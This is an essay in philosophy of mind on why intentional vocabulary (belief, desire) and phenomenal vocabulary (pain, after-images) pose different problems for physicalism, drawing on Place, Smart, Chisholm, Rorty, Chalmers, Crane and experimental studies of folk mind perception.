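# Belief and sensation: why intentional and phenomenal vocabulary pose different problems for physicalism

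## Beliefs, pains and what physicalism claims

"She believes the train is late" and "her tooth hurts" both describe a person's mind, but the first reports a state that is about something, the train being late, and the second reports how something feels. Philosophers of mind therefore distinguish two vocabularies. Intentional vocabulary consists of words for states that are about something, such as "believes that" and "wants". ("Intentional" is a technical term here and does not mean "on purpose".) Phenomenal vocabulary consists of words for states that people pick out by how they feel, such as "pain", "itch" and "after-image", the patch of colour that lingers after a bright light. What an intentional state is about is called its content. What an experience is like for the person who has it is called its phenomenal character, and philosophers also call such felt qualities qualia.

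The distinction matters to physicalists, who hold that everything is physical or wholly determined by what is physical. They need to explain both reports, and the two explanations seem to have little in common. For the belief, they have to explain how a state of one woman's brain can be about a train several miles away, and about its being late rather than full. The belief may also be false. If the train is on time, there is no late train for her brain state to be related to, yet it is still the belief that the train is late. Stones and kidneys are not about anything and cannot be mistaken, so it is fair to ask how living tissue in the brain can be about something and be mistaken.

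An account of toothache has to explain why it hurts. A dentist can trace the decay, the inflamed pulp and the signals that travel along the nerve to the brain, but one can still ask why these processes come with this feeling, or with any feeling. An account of how brain states keep track of trains would not obviously answer that question, nor would an account of why toothache hurts explain how a thought can be about a timetable.

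### What physicalists hold

The word "physicalism" entered philosophy in the 1930s through Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap, members of the Vienna Circle, which regarded metaphysics as nonsense. Daniel Stoljar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001), notes that the thesis often attributed to them is about language: every statement means the same as some statement in physical terms. On that view, "her tooth hurts" would mean the same as a sentence about her body. Contemporary physicalists have dropped this claim about meaning. Their thesis is about the world, and they can hold it while admitting that talk of toothache does not mean the same as talk of nerves.

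Physicalists need some relation that ties everything else to the physical. One candidate is supervenience, which the philosopher David Lewis explained with a dot-matrix picture. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and blank spaces, and no two pictures could differ in symmetry without differing somewhere in their dots. Symmetry therefore supervenes on the dots, and physicalists hold that beliefs and pains supervene on the physical in the same way. In Stoljar's formulation, physicalism is true of our world if and only if every possible world (a complete way things could have been) that matches ours physically matches it in all respects.

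He also explains why supervenience is too weak to define physicalism. A dualist, who holds that the mental and the physical differ in nature, could accept supervenience and add that the physical facts necessitate the mental ones. Kit Fine's example of Socrates shows how that might be possible. The set whose only member is Socrates exists whenever Socrates does, so the facts about the set supervene on the facts about the man, but a set is a very different thing from a man. Most philosophers who accept the objection keep supervenience as a requirement on physicalism and look for a closer relation to complete the definition.

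The philosopher of science Carl Hempel posed a dilemma about the word "physical". If it covers whatever present-day physics describes, physicalism is false, because present-day physics is incomplete. If it covers whatever a finished physics would describe, physicalism is trivial, because nobody can say what that physics would contain, and it might contain minds. Stoljar answers that people understand many concepts they cannot define. Many disputes about belief and pain do not need a definition, because the physical states at issue are states of nerve cells, which are physical if anything is.

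Identity is a closer relation than supervenience, and it comes in a weaker and a stronger form. J. J. C. Smart, an early defender of the view that sensations are brain processes, explains the difference in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* with a telegram that reads "love and love and love". The telegram contains five word tokens, counting every occurrence, but only two word types, "love" and "and". Token identity, the weaker form, is the claim that each particular mental event is some particular physical event. For example, this woman's toothache at noon on Tuesday is a certain event in her brain. Type identity, the stronger form, is the claim that a kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, so that toothache in general is a certain sort of neural activity, whoever has it.

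Token identity is not enough for physicalism, because a property dualist can agree that every mental event is a physical event and add that some of these events also have non-physical properties. Type identity rules out property dualism, but it is a strong claim. My toothache may involve a different neural process from yours, and a creature with a silicon brain might have toothache too. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for the possibility that one kind of mental state can be realised by several kinds of physical state. Pain is the common example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, where the thesis appears as a premise of the most influential argument against the early identity theories. If pain is one sort of process in people and another in octopuses, pain as such cannot be identical with either. Smart thought the objection was overstated,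 because similarity comes in degrees. He would expect his toothache today to be very similar to yesterday's, quite similar to his wife's and somewhat similar to his cat's, but he would not be confident about an extraterrestrial's.

Functionalists accept multiple realisation and build on it. Janet Levin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), defines functionalism as the view that what makes something a mental state of a given type is the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever its internal constitution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to mouse traps rather than diamonds. A diamond has to be carbon with a particular lattice, while anything that catches mice is a mouse trap. For a functionalist, toothache is whatever state is typically caused by tooth decay and typically causes wincing. The belief that the train is late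 is whatever state typically results from reading the departure board and typically leads someone who dislikes cold platforms to go to the café. A functionalist can also accept token identity. Some, including Lewis, have gone further and used functionalism to argue that mental states are brain states. They propose defining a mental state by its role and then finding out which brain state plays that role.

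The argument that most often persuades people of physicalism today applies to both reports. The woman's belief sends her to the café and her toothache brings her hand to her jaw, and these movements are physical events. The argument's first premise is that every event that has a cause has a physical cause, and its second is that mental events cause bodily movements. Its third is that when one event causes another, no other event also causes the second unless that other event supervenes on the first. If all three are true, the belief and the toothache must supervene on physical events. An opponent can deny the second premise and say that mental events are by-products that cause nothing physical, or attack the third with the example of a firing squad in which two soldiers each fire a fatal shot. Stoljar grants that the firing squad is an exception but finds it hard to believe that such exceptions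 are widespread, and the objection requires one every time somebody acts on a belief or a pain. He still describes the argument's success as somewhat unclear.

### What the words mean and what they pick out

Intentional and phenomenal vocabulary each raise two questions, and much confusion comes from treating them as one. The semantic question is what the words mean and how they come to apply to anything. The metaphysical question is what the words refer to in a physical world. In the textbook *Matter and Consciousness* (1984), Paul Churchland, a philosopher sympathetic to materialism, calls these the semantical and ontological problems.

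Churchland sets out two answers to the semantic question for "pain". On the first, people learn the word by attaching it to a sensation of their own. On the second, they learn that pain is a state that bodily damage often causes and that in turn causes distress, wincing and moaning. Materialists tend to prefer the second, because a purely physical state could have those causes and effects. Dualists have tended to prefer the first, which makes the felt quality central to the word's meaning. The first answer is implausible for belief because, as Churchland points out in a later chapter, there are potentially infinitely many beliefs, and they do not each have a distinctive feeling. An answer about meaning can therefore make one view of the mind easier to hold without showing that the view is true.

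In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place used the standard example of lightning to defend the hypothesis that consciousness is a process in the brain. He first conceded that statements about sensations are not statements about brain processes. People can describe their sensations without knowing that they have brains, they check the two kinds of statement in different ways, and it is not contradictory to say that someone is in pain while nothing is going on in his brain, however unlikely that may be. Place's opponents took these facts to show that sensations and brain processes are two different things.

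Place replied that they had confused two uses of "is". In "a square is an equilateral rectangle", the word gives a definition, and the sentence is true because of what its words mean. In "his table is an old packing case", it gives a composition. "Table" and "packing case" mean different things, and someone has to look to find out whether the sentence is true, but there is only one object. "Lightning is a motion of electric charges" also gives a composition. Observers cannot see the charges however closely they look at a flash, and it took physical theory and experiment to establish that they were there. Yet nobody concludes that the flash and the discharge are two separate things.

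Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, answered the familiar objection that aches cannot be brain processes because a peasant who knows nothing of neurophysiology can talk perfectly well about his aches. Smart replied that the same man can talk about lightning though he knows nothing of electricity. Two expressions can differ in meaning and refer to the same thing, as "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus. The thesis that sensations are brain processes therefore does not imply that statements about sensations can be translated into statements about brain processes, and a difference in meaning does not refute it.

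A physicalist needs a reason to say that pains are identical with brain processes and not merely correlated with them. The tides are correlated with the phases of the moon, but the two are not identical. Place proposed that two sets of observations concern a single event when the scientific account directly explains the everyday observations. In the case of lightning, charges moving through the air produce the visual stimulation that makes people report a flash. The moon, by contrast, affects the person measuring the tide only through its effect on the water. By this standard, identifying pains with brain processes requires showing that the brain processes explain what people report about their pains. Place offered the identity as a reasonable scientific hypothesis, and the lightning example only answers an objection to it.

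Lightning also differs from pain in a way that Smart's careful definition brings out. By "lightning" he meant the public event in the sky, and he set aside the way lightning looks, which he took to be a brain state in the observer. That is sensible for lightning, but it is much less clear what one could set aside with a toothache, where the way it feels is what is under discussion.

### Where the division comes from

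Modern interest in aboutness goes back to Franz Brentano, who argued in 1874 that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object and that no physical phenomenon is. He offered this as the mark of everything mental, including sensation, so the contrast between belief and pain is not really his. Later philosophers took from him the suspicion that aboutness does not fit into a physical description.

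The contrast owes more to the uneven success of behaviourism. Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher whose *The Concept of Mind* appeared in 1949, explained many mental words as descriptions of how people are disposed to behave. To believe that the train is late is, roughly, to be inclined to say so if asked, to walk when one would otherwise run, and so on. This has some plausibility for belief, and if it is right, it is a mistake to look for an inner thing that the word "belief" names. Toothache was harder to explain this way. Ryle treated "my tooth hurts" as an avowal, a piece of behaviour like a sophisticated wince. Smart, who had once held a behaviourist view himself, later called this notion attractive but quite implausible, and observed that Ryle had to some extent seen the weakness in his treatment of inner experience. Place thought the dispositional analysis was fundamentally sound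 for "believing" and "wanting" but left an "intractable residue" of concepts to do with sensation and imagery, and he proposed the identity with brain processes only for that residue.

Herbert Feigl, a former member of the Vienna Circle who arrived at the identity theory independently, gave the division its best-known labels. In a postscript written about ten years after Feigl (1958) and published in *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, he described the mind-body problem as a cluster of three issues: sentience, sapience and selfhood. Sentience is having experiences with a felt quality, such as the toothache. Sapience is thought, with its intentionality, and includes the belief about the train. Selfhood concerns what a person is and what unites one person's consciousness, so that the woman with the belief is also the woman with the toothache. Feigl reported that philosophers disagreed about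 which issue was central. He considered all three equally important, but said that sentience had always troubled him most. He agreed that intentional features, in Brentano's sense, cannot be reduced to a physical description. He did not consider this a serious flaw in physicalism, because he thought that logic cannot be reduced to psychology in much the same way.

Feigl's worry about sentience appears in a conversation he had with Albert Einstein in Princeton in April 1954. Feigl asked whether a perfect physical map of the universe in space and time would leave out the qualities of immediate experience, which he called its "internal illumination". Einstein answered that without this illumination the world would be "nothing but a pile of dirt". Feigl took the reply to suggest that a physical account could be complete in one way and incomplete in another, and he thought stating this consistently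 was the hardest task facing the identity theory. In *Some crucial issues of mind-body monism* (1981), he wrote that the connections between the three strands make it hazardous to separate them. The toothache gives this some support, since it seems to be *in a tooth*, which looks a little like aboutness.

In his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stoljar reports that philosophers often divide the problems of physicalism into those of qualia and those of intentionality, and that most consider intentionality the less serious threat. (He adds a further problem about numbers and other abstract objects, which is not specific to minds.) Ned Block and David Chalmers, two leading writers on consciousness, both distinguish the intentional side of the mind from the phenomenal side and take the phenomenal side to be the central issue. Chalmers, echoing a distinction of Noam Chomsky's,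 says that intentionality is a problem and qualia are a mystery. These philosophers are ranking the two by how worrying they look, which does not mean that anyone has solved the problem of intentionality. Stoljar concludes that the issues are still wide open both for the main argument he discusses about intentionality, which Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein, and for the leading argument about qualia.

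## How the two vocabularies are told apart

The rough descriptions "about something" and "how it feels" are enough to distinguish a belief about a train from a toothache, but not to classify hunger, anxiety or seeing a bus. Philosophers have proposed more exact tests for such cases, though the tests do not all give the same results.

### Chisholm's marks of intentional vocabulary

Brentano's claim that mental phenomena are directed at objects gives no way to tell whether a particular state is directed at one. In *Perceiving* (1957), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm supplied a method that examines the sentences reporting mental states, not the states themselves. Diogenes could have looked for an honest man even if there had been none, but he could not have sat in his tub without a tub. Chisholm thought that "believes", "wants" and "hopes" are like "looks for" in this respect. He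 gave three marks of intentional sentences, any one of which is enough to make a simple sentence intentional.

The first mark concerns existence. A sentence containing a name or description is intentional if neither the sentence nor its denial implies that there is, or that there is not, anything the name or description applies to. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" meets this condition because it could be true or false whether or not honest men exist. "Diogenes sits in his tub" does not, because it implies that there is a tub.

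The second mark concerns whether a sentence settles the truth of a clause it contains. "James believes there are tigers in India" is intentional because neither it nor its denial settles whether there are tigers in India. "He succeeded in visiting India" lacks this mark because it implies that he went. "He is able to visit India" also lacks it because, although the sentence does not imply that he goes, its denial, "he is not able to visit India", implies that he does not. Chisholm includes denials in his definition to exclude sentences like this.

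The third mark is that replacing a name with another name or description of the same thing can make a true sentence false. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman as president, but nobody in 1944 knew that the man who would succeed Truman was in command. Philosophers call a place in a sentence where such a swap can make a truth false an opaque context. Chisholm needed this mark to cover words like "know" and "see". "She knows that the train is late" can be true only if the train is late, so it fails the test of truth, but it passes this third test.

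"Her tooth hurts" has none of the marks of intentional vocabulary. It implies that she has a tooth, and it contains no embedded clause that could be false while the whole sentence is true. If the tooth is the one her dentist filled in March, then the tooth her dentist filled in March hurts, even if she has forgotten which one that was.

The marks also pick out some sentences that have nothing to do with minds. Chisholm's examples include a weapon that is "capable of causing the destruction of Boston" and a cash register that "knows that 7 and 5 are 12". He answered that people can easily restate these facts by saying that Boston would be destroyed if someone placed the weapon suitably, and that the register produces a slip marked "12" if someone presses the right keys. His considered thesis is therefore that people can describe everything non-psychological without intentional sentences, except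 perhaps comparisons such as "some lizards look like dragons". To describe belief or perception, they must use either intentional sentences or special terms that they need for nothing else. For example, one could say of a man who takes something to be a deer that "his perceptual environment is deer-inclusive". That sentence lacks the marks, but "deer-inclusive" has no use outside psychology.

Chisholm's test is harder to apply than it first appears, because a sentence that has one of the marks may have a paraphrase without any of them that nobody has found. "It is likely that the train is late" has one of the marks, since neither it nor its denial settles whether the train is late. Yet it does not appear to report anyone's state of mind, so a defender of Chisholm would have to restate it, perhaps in terms of how often such trains are late.

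The marks also leave out part of the mind, since toothache is as mental as belief and has none of them. *On the Indispensability of Intentionality* (1972) called the first version of Chisholm's criterion, from 1955, the best anyone had offered, but argued that using intentionality to define the mind was futile. The criterion does not need to define the mind in order to sort vocabulary.

### Feel, timing and authority

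The usual test for phenomenal vocabulary is whether there is something it is like to be in the state a term describes. Chalmers's *Facing Up to the Problem* (1995) uses this phrase to say what makes a mental state conscious. There is something it is like to have a toothache, but there seems to be nothing it is like to believe that Paris is in France while asleep or busy with a crossword. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers adds a version for words, which asks whether something could be an instance of a mental notion without any particular felt quality. If it could, as with learning, the notion is probably not phenomenal. If it could not, as seems true of sensation, feeling is at least central to the notion.

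The phrase "what it is like" is less precise than its popularity suggests. James Tartaglia points out in *Marks of the Mental* that we can loosely say what a collision between two snooker balls is like. There is nothing it is like to be one of the balls, and the philosophical phrase is meant to capture that difference. But if someone asks what thinking about algebra and a sharp pain in the kneecap have in common, it is hard to say more than that there is something it is like to have each.

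Phenomenal states also occur at particular times. A toothache can begin at noon, get worse over lunch and stop at three, but it would be odd to say this of a person's belief that Paris is in France. Philosophers call a belief of this kind dispositional, because a person can have it for years without thinking of it. Timing is not enough to identify phenomenal states, since tooth decay and silent thoughts also occur at particular times.

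Another test is how much authority speakers have about their own mental states. If a dentist finds nothing wrong with a tooth, the patient may be mistaken about its condition, but few people would tell her that it does not hurt. The philosopher Norman Malcolm held that other people can doubt whether he is in pain, or be mistaken about it, but that he cannot. A. J. Ayer made the weaker claim that the speaker may not be infallible but "still his word is sovereign". Speakers have somewhat less authority about their beliefs. If a man sincerely says that he trusts his business partner but never leaves him alone with the till, an observer may reasonably conclude that the man does not trust him.

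### What pains and beliefs have in common

The American philosopher Richard Rorty asked why both families are called mental if different tests pick them out, and he first tried to answer by appealing to the speaker's authority. *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility* (Tortoreto, 2024) sets out his 1970 proposal, which separated mental events, such as thoughts and sensations, from mental features, such as beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. Rorty thought that only the events had ever suggested a separate mental realm. If people had known only that human beings have beliefs and desires and act on them, he wrote, there would have been no mind-body problem, only two ways of describing human behaviour, one of which mentions reasons.

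Rorty proposed that mental events differ from other events in that reports of them are incorrigible. In his sense, a person's belief at a certain time is incorrigible if no accepted procedure could make it rational to believe the opposite. The philosopher David Armstrong had objected to stronger versions of the idea, arguing that where nobody can be wrong, it is meaningless to say that somebody is right. As Tortoreto points out, Rorty's version escapes this objection, because a person may be mistaken about a pain even if others have no accepted way to show it. Incorrigibility therefore depends on which procedures people accept. If they came to trust brain scans over sincere reports, nothing would meet Rorty's criterion for the mental, and he built an argument for eliminating the mental on this possibility.

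Reports of beliefs and fears are corrigible, because later behaviour can override them. Rorty thought that people seldom override them, and that they are less likely to do so when the state is more momentary. For example, saying that one is afraid of the green slime one has just met differs little from saying that one felt fright on meeting it. He called such reports nearly incorrigible and thought they were enough like reports of pain to put beliefs and pains under one heading.

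Tortoreto defends a version of this view but concedes that it gives a sufficient, not a necessary, condition for being mental. He argues that it handles the case of the Hogan twins better than the idea of private access does. The twins are joined at the head, share a neural bridge and report direct awareness of each other's sensations. Even if two people feel the same pain, he says, no procedure could correct either of them. That seems right as long as the twins agree. If one reported a pain and the other, equally well placed to know, denied it, each report would be some evidence against the other.

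By the time of *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Rorty had given up incorrigibility as the mark of the mental. He complained that pains and beliefs seem to have nothing in common except that people refuse to call them physical. Pains are not about anything, and beliefs do not feel like anything. Mental images and passing thoughts feel like something and are also about something. Rorty suggested that these were Descartes's models of the mental, and that philosophers then counted pains as mental because they feel like something and beliefs because they are about something. If so, the category of the mental is left over from a theory that few philosophers still accept.

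Tartaglia thinks that, to answer the complaint, anyone who proposes a common mark of the mental must explain how noticing it could have led people to group pains with beliefs and contrast both with the physical. In his view, having no answer would be serious, because if "mental" only meant "intentional or phenomenal or both", one might as well have a single word for people's hair colour and their intentional states. But he thinks the two families are connected. If the content of a yellowish-orange after-image changes to red, its felt quality must change too, which would be puzzling if content and felt quality had nothing to do with each other.

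Tartaglia argues that neither aboutness nor feeling explains why people classed pain with belief. Philosophers who hold that pain is directed at something reached that view through theory, mostly since the 1960s, so aboutness cannot be the reason. Feeling cannot be the reason either, because silent thought and bodily sensation have little noticeable in common. Sensations vary in intensity, draw attention to a part of the body and occur involuntarily, while thinking is largely under people's control and rather like hearing oneself talk.

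Tartaglia himself proposes that the central cases of mental states were grouped together because they are introspectible, meaning that people can be aware of them by being in them. Unlike the senses, introspection does not present its objects as having a size, a shape and a place, which would explain why people contrasted thoughts and pains with physical things. The proposal can accommodate states that nobody can introspect, such as those of blindsight patients, who respond to objects in a part of the visual field where they say they see nothing, because it is about how the group began, and scientists may extend the group for good reasons.

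The proposal is weakest for dispositional belief. Tartaglia accepts that having such a belief does not by itself make a person aware of it, and says that people often discover their beliefs by going through their memories and reactions. A friend who knew the same history could discover many of those beliefs in much the same way. Introspectibility therefore explains well why people call both families "mental", but it connects them more loosely than it connects a toothache with a passing thought.

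### Hard cases

Some states, of which fear is perhaps the most familiar, pass tests from both lists. A woman can fear a burglar who does not exist, so "she fears the burglar downstairs" has Chisholm's mark of existence, and being frightened feels like something. But a lifelong fear of flying passes the intentional test even when the person is not feeling afraid. Rorty put fear among the mental features that behaviour can contradict, but Tortoreto points out that people can feel afraid and act bravely, so their behaviour may be poor evidence against what they say they feel.

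The word "hunger" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean a sensation or a desire. The gnawing in the stomach comes and goes and feels like something. The desire for food is intentional. In Chisholm's example, a horse can desire to be fed even though nobody is going to feed it. Either can also occur without the other. Someone recovering from an illness may feel empty but have no wish to eat, and someone who has just finished dinner may want pudding.

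Seeing fails to fit the usual division of mental states into propositional attitudes and states with a felt quality for a different reason. Seeing that the bus is coming is an experience, but it also has a content, which a that-clause reports. Crane (2003), in *The Intentional Structure of Consciousness*, uses cases like this to argue against the division. He adds that seeing red does not feel like anything in the way an itch does, since there is no feeling of redness around the eyes. Seeing therefore lacks a felt quality if that means something like the quality of a sensation, but if it means only that the state is conscious, many propositional attitudes have it too.

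Moods seem to pass the phenomenal tests and fail the intentional ones. John Searle gives the example of anxiety that is not about anything. Crane has replied that moods are directed very broadly, so that in depression the whole world seems pointless and colourless. Voltolini (2013), in *The Mark of the Mental*, objects that this does not meet Crane's own condition that a state directed at an object should be able to have an object that does not exist, since it is unclear how anyone could be depressed about a non-existent world. Tartaglia's comparison with hope also counts against Crane. One can hope for something as general as a good life, but nobody thinks one can hope without hoping for something, whereas many people think one can be anxious about nothing. The traditional classification looks right, at least as a report of how moods strike people.

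A pain felt in the foot is like a mood in that it feels like something, and like a perception in that it has a place. Crane makes a good case that this place belongs to the feeling itself and is not just something the sufferer believes about it. A philosopher who becomes convinced that pains are brain states will believe that her pain is in her brain, but it will still feel as if it were in her foot. The felt location persists despite contrary evidence, whereas a belief would normally give way. People may also feel pain in a foot that has been amputated, so "she feels a pain in her left foot" does not imply that there is a foot. On that reading, the sentence has Chisholm's mark of existence after all.

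Crane also argues that bodily sensations present their objects in a particular way, just as thoughts do. This feature of thought is what makes the two descriptions of Eisenhower hard to swap. A person may have a pain in the liver without knowing that she has a liver, and be able to say only that it hurts "over here". Chisholm's test does not clearly detect this, because "she has a pain in her liver" may be true whatever she knows about her anatomy. Voltolini denies that bodily sensations are directed at anything, and the outcome of this dispute matters a great deal to philosophers who want to explain all experience by content. For sorting words, the dispute shows that "pain in the foot" is less purely phenomenal than "pain".

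Finally, some thoughts come to mind suddenly, as in Crane's example of realising that now is the time to book a table at a restaurant. Such a thought has content, happens at a particular moment and is conscious, but whether it has a felt quality of its own is disputed. Rorty's test groups it with the toothache, as an event on which the thinker's word is final, while Chisholm's marks group it with the belief about the train. The two classifications are compatible, because Rorty was separating events from standing features and Chisholm was separating sentences with a special logic from the rest.

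### The two senses of "pain"

Chalmers treats the hard cases together by distinguishing two concepts of mind. Under the phenomenal concept, a mental state is one that feels a certain way. Under the psychological concept, it is one that plays the right sort of part in causing or explaining behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. He thinks neither concept is the only correct account of mind, because they apply to different things and both are real. The habit of conflating them goes back to Descartes, who thought it self-evident that the mind is aware of everything in it. Freud's unconscious desires made sense only because people were willing to call something a desire based on what it made someone do.

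Many everyday words have both senses. On this view, Churchland's two accounts of "pain", as a felt quality and as a state with typical causes and effects, are both right. The two usually occur together, so speakers rarely have to choose between them. Philosophers have tried to force the choice, for instance by asking whether a creature that had the state with those causes and effects but no feeling would really be in pain. The answer seems to be no, but people also speak of a pain that lasts all day, even if the sufferer sometimes does not feel it. Chalmers thinks that nothing important depends on the answer. He recommends using the terms "phenomenal pain" and "psychological pain" and asking separately what explains each.

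Unconscious perception makes more sense to most people than unconscious sensation, so "perception" is the more psychological term and "sensation" the more phenomenal one. Learning and memory are largely psychological, and emotions have strong elements of both. Chalmers regards belief as the most complicated case. Its central feature is that it is about something, and he thinks that its role in a person's reasoning and conduct, perhaps together with the thinker's relation to things in the environment, accounts for most of what people mean by "belief". He leaves room for a richer concept on which only a conscious being truly believes anything.

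This approach distinguishes aspects of states. We can ask what fear is about, what it does and how it feels without deciding whether it is "really" intentional or "really" phenomenal. This seems to me the right lesson to draw from hunger and seeing too. But Chalmers's psychological aspect is not the same as content, so the matter is not settled. Learning to balance on a bicycle is psychological in his sense, though it need not be about anything, and a physicalist who had explained what a belief does would still have to show that this explains what it is about. Tartaglia's objection also stands. If two concepts happen to apply to the same creatures, we still need to explain why people have the single word "mental".

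### Whether ordinary speakers draw the line

Philosophers often speak as if everyone distinguished thinking from feeling, and since the 2000s psychologists and philosophers have tested this by asking people which kinds of thing can be in which states. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 completed online surveys from 2,040 people. Each survey presented 13 characters, including a fetus, a five-year-old girl, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Respondents compared all 78 pairs on a single mental capacity or personal judgement, saying, for example, whether the girl was more or less able to feel pain than the chimpanzee.

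The researchers then looked for groups of capacities whose ratings rose and fell together from one character to the next. They found two, which they called Experience and Agency. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation and included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency accounted for 8 per cent and included self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Respondents rated God high in Agency and low in Experience. Judgements of how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated more strongly with Agency (0.82) than with Experience (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with Experience (0.85) than with Agency (0.26).

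This division is a poor match for the philosophers' distinction between intentional and phenomenal states, though the two look similar and readers have often equated them. Desire is a standard intentional state, but in these data it is grouped with pain, as are pride and embarrassment, which are usually about something. The 18 capacities did not include belief.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argued that Gray and colleagues' method measured how people think characters differ from one another, which need not be how people divide up mental life. In four large studies, they asked participants about 40 capacities in beings such as a beetle and a robot, and examined which capacities people tended to grant or withhold together. They found three groups, which they called body, heart and mind. Hunger and pain belong to the body, embarrassment and pride to the heart, and remembering and seeing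 to the mind. Each group includes elements of both experience and agency. If they are right, the ordinary division does not follow the boundary between feeling and aboutness, since people group seeing with memory rather than with pain.

Corporations seemed to offer a more direct test, because people say that companies want and intend things, but a company has no body to feel with. In *Intuitions about consciousness* (2008), Knobe and Prinz asked people how natural various sentences sounded. Participants accepted sentences about what a company believes or wants, but resisted ones such as "Acme Corporation is now experiencing great joy". Knobe and Prinz concluded that people treat states involving phenomenal consciousness differently from other states, and that physical make-up matters specially to the conscious ones. A human shape was apparently not required. Participants were asked whether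 an enchanted chair that thinks, plans and complains could feel happy or sad, and their average answer was 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.8 for Acme.

The philosopher Adam Arico objected to the wording of one pair of sentences: "Acme Corp is upset about the court's recent ruling" and "Acme Corp is feeling upset". The second adds "feeling" but also leaves out what Acme is upset about, so either change might explain a difference in ratings. In his own studies, Arico found that supplying this kind of context affected people's judgements. Sytsma and Machery argued more broadly that companies differ from people in what they do and how they work, as well as in what they are made of, and that the enchanted chair behaves much more like a person than Acme does. People might be responding to those differences without any idea of phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma and Machery also found no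 significant difference between attributions with and without "feels". Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, suggested that sentences about what a company wants may only be a way of talking about its members. Given these criticisms, the corporation studies cannot establish that ordinary speakers recognise the philosophers' distinction.

Sytsma and Machery followed this in 2010 with an experiment comparing seeing red and feeling pain, which philosophers regard as equally phenomenal. In one story, a simple robot picked out a red box when told to. In another, the box gave the robot an electric shock, and it let go and moved away. Other participants read the same stories about an undergraduate. Philosophers tended to deny that the robot saw red or felt pain. People without philosophical training tended to say that it saw red but did not feel pain. Sytsma and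 Machery proposed that ordinary people care about whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant, and do not group colours and pains together as things with a felt quality. Alternatively, people may have taken "saw red" in Chalmers's psychological sense, to mean that the robot detected the colour, and "felt pain" in the phenomenal sense. The answers would then show that people tend to read the two phrases in different senses, but not that they lack the concept of a felt quality. When Sytsma asked participants why a simple robot could not feel pain, they tended to mention that it was metal, mechanical or not biological, which somewhat supports the idea that the body matters to them.

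In *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, Kevin Reuter reviews claims including that people have no everyday concept of consciousness and that they widely accept that there are pains nobody feels. If the second claim is correct, "pain" in ordinary use fails the test that was supposed to make it the model phenomenal word, since something could be a pain without feeling like anything. Philosophers can still use the word for the feeling alone, as Chalmers proposes, but they cannot then cite ordinary usage as evidence that "pain" means the feeling.

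## What words for sensations mean

Ordinary usage does not settle what "pain" means, so philosophers have proposed their own accounts of sensation words. Smart tested his on the report "I see a yellowish-orange after-image". He preferred this example to pain because he thought being in pain involves distress, a kind of agitation that raises separate questions. Nothing on the wall in front of the speaker is yellowish-orange, and a surgeon looking into her brain would find nothing yellowish-orange either. Yet she seems to be saying something true about herself, and the accounts disagree about what it is.

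### Private names and avowals

The simplest account is that she is using a private name. She once had a certain kind of experience, which nobody else could inspect, attached the words "yellowish-orange after-image" to it, and is now saying that she has another of the same kind. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein compared this to a community where everyone has a box, calls what is in it a "beetle", and cannot look into anyone else's box. People could talk about beetles in the same way even if the boxes contained different things or some were empty, so what "beetle" means in their language cannot depend on what is in any one box. Smart states the general worry that a rule of language must have public criteria for its correct application. If nobody could ever tell that the speaker had misapplied her words, it is hard to see what rule she would be following.

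The objection shows only that privately naming experiences cannot give words a shared meaning, not that people have no private experiences. As Smart points out, if the objection is sound, it also threatens every view that treats people's descriptions of their experiences as genuine reports, including Descartes's.

A physicalist can deny that statements about sensations are reports, as Ryle did when he treated "my tooth hurts" as a sort of wince. On this avowal view, someone who says she has a yellowish-orange after-image is expressing, not reporting, a temptation to say that there is a yellowish-orange patch on the wall. She may know that there is no such patch. Smart compares "I love you", which is normally part of loving someone and not information about the speaker. He found the view in Wittgenstein's remark that the verbal expression of pain "replaces crying and does not describe it",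 but he acknowledged that people who had known Wittgenstein thought this reading too behaviouristic.

The view that "I have an after-image" is an avowal, not a report, appeals to physicalists because it leaves them only the speaker's behaviour to explain. Smart felt this appeal but could not accept the view, because the speaker seemed to him to be making a genuine report. There is further reason to agree with him, since the speaker could be lying, whereas a wince is neither true nor false. She can also say "if I still see the after-image in an hour, I'll ring the optician", which expresses no temptation to say anything about the wall now. The words seem to mean the same in both sentences, and a defender of avowals would have to explain how they can.

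### Smart's topic-neutral paraphrase

Smart thought that people describe their experiences indirectly, with words they learned for public things. In his paraphrase, a speaker who reports an orange sensation is saying something like "There is something going on which is like what is going on when" her eyes are open, she is awake and there is an orange in good light in front of her. She learned "orange" from oranges, where other people could correct her. Later she learned to say "it looks as though there is" a patch of light on the wall when she suspected that there was none. This account meets Wittgenstein's demand for public criteria, because it explains words for experiences through the criteria people use for public objects such as walls and fruit.

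The answer would be circular if "orange" itself meant "producing orange sensations". Smart therefore explained colours by people's ability to sort things. Calling something red roughly means that a person with normal sight would not easily pick it out of a heap of geranium petals but would pick it out of a heap of lettuce leaves. Even a colour-blind person can apply this test using someone else as a "colour meter". Smart did not offer this as an exact definition, since people can understand "red" without having heard of geraniums.

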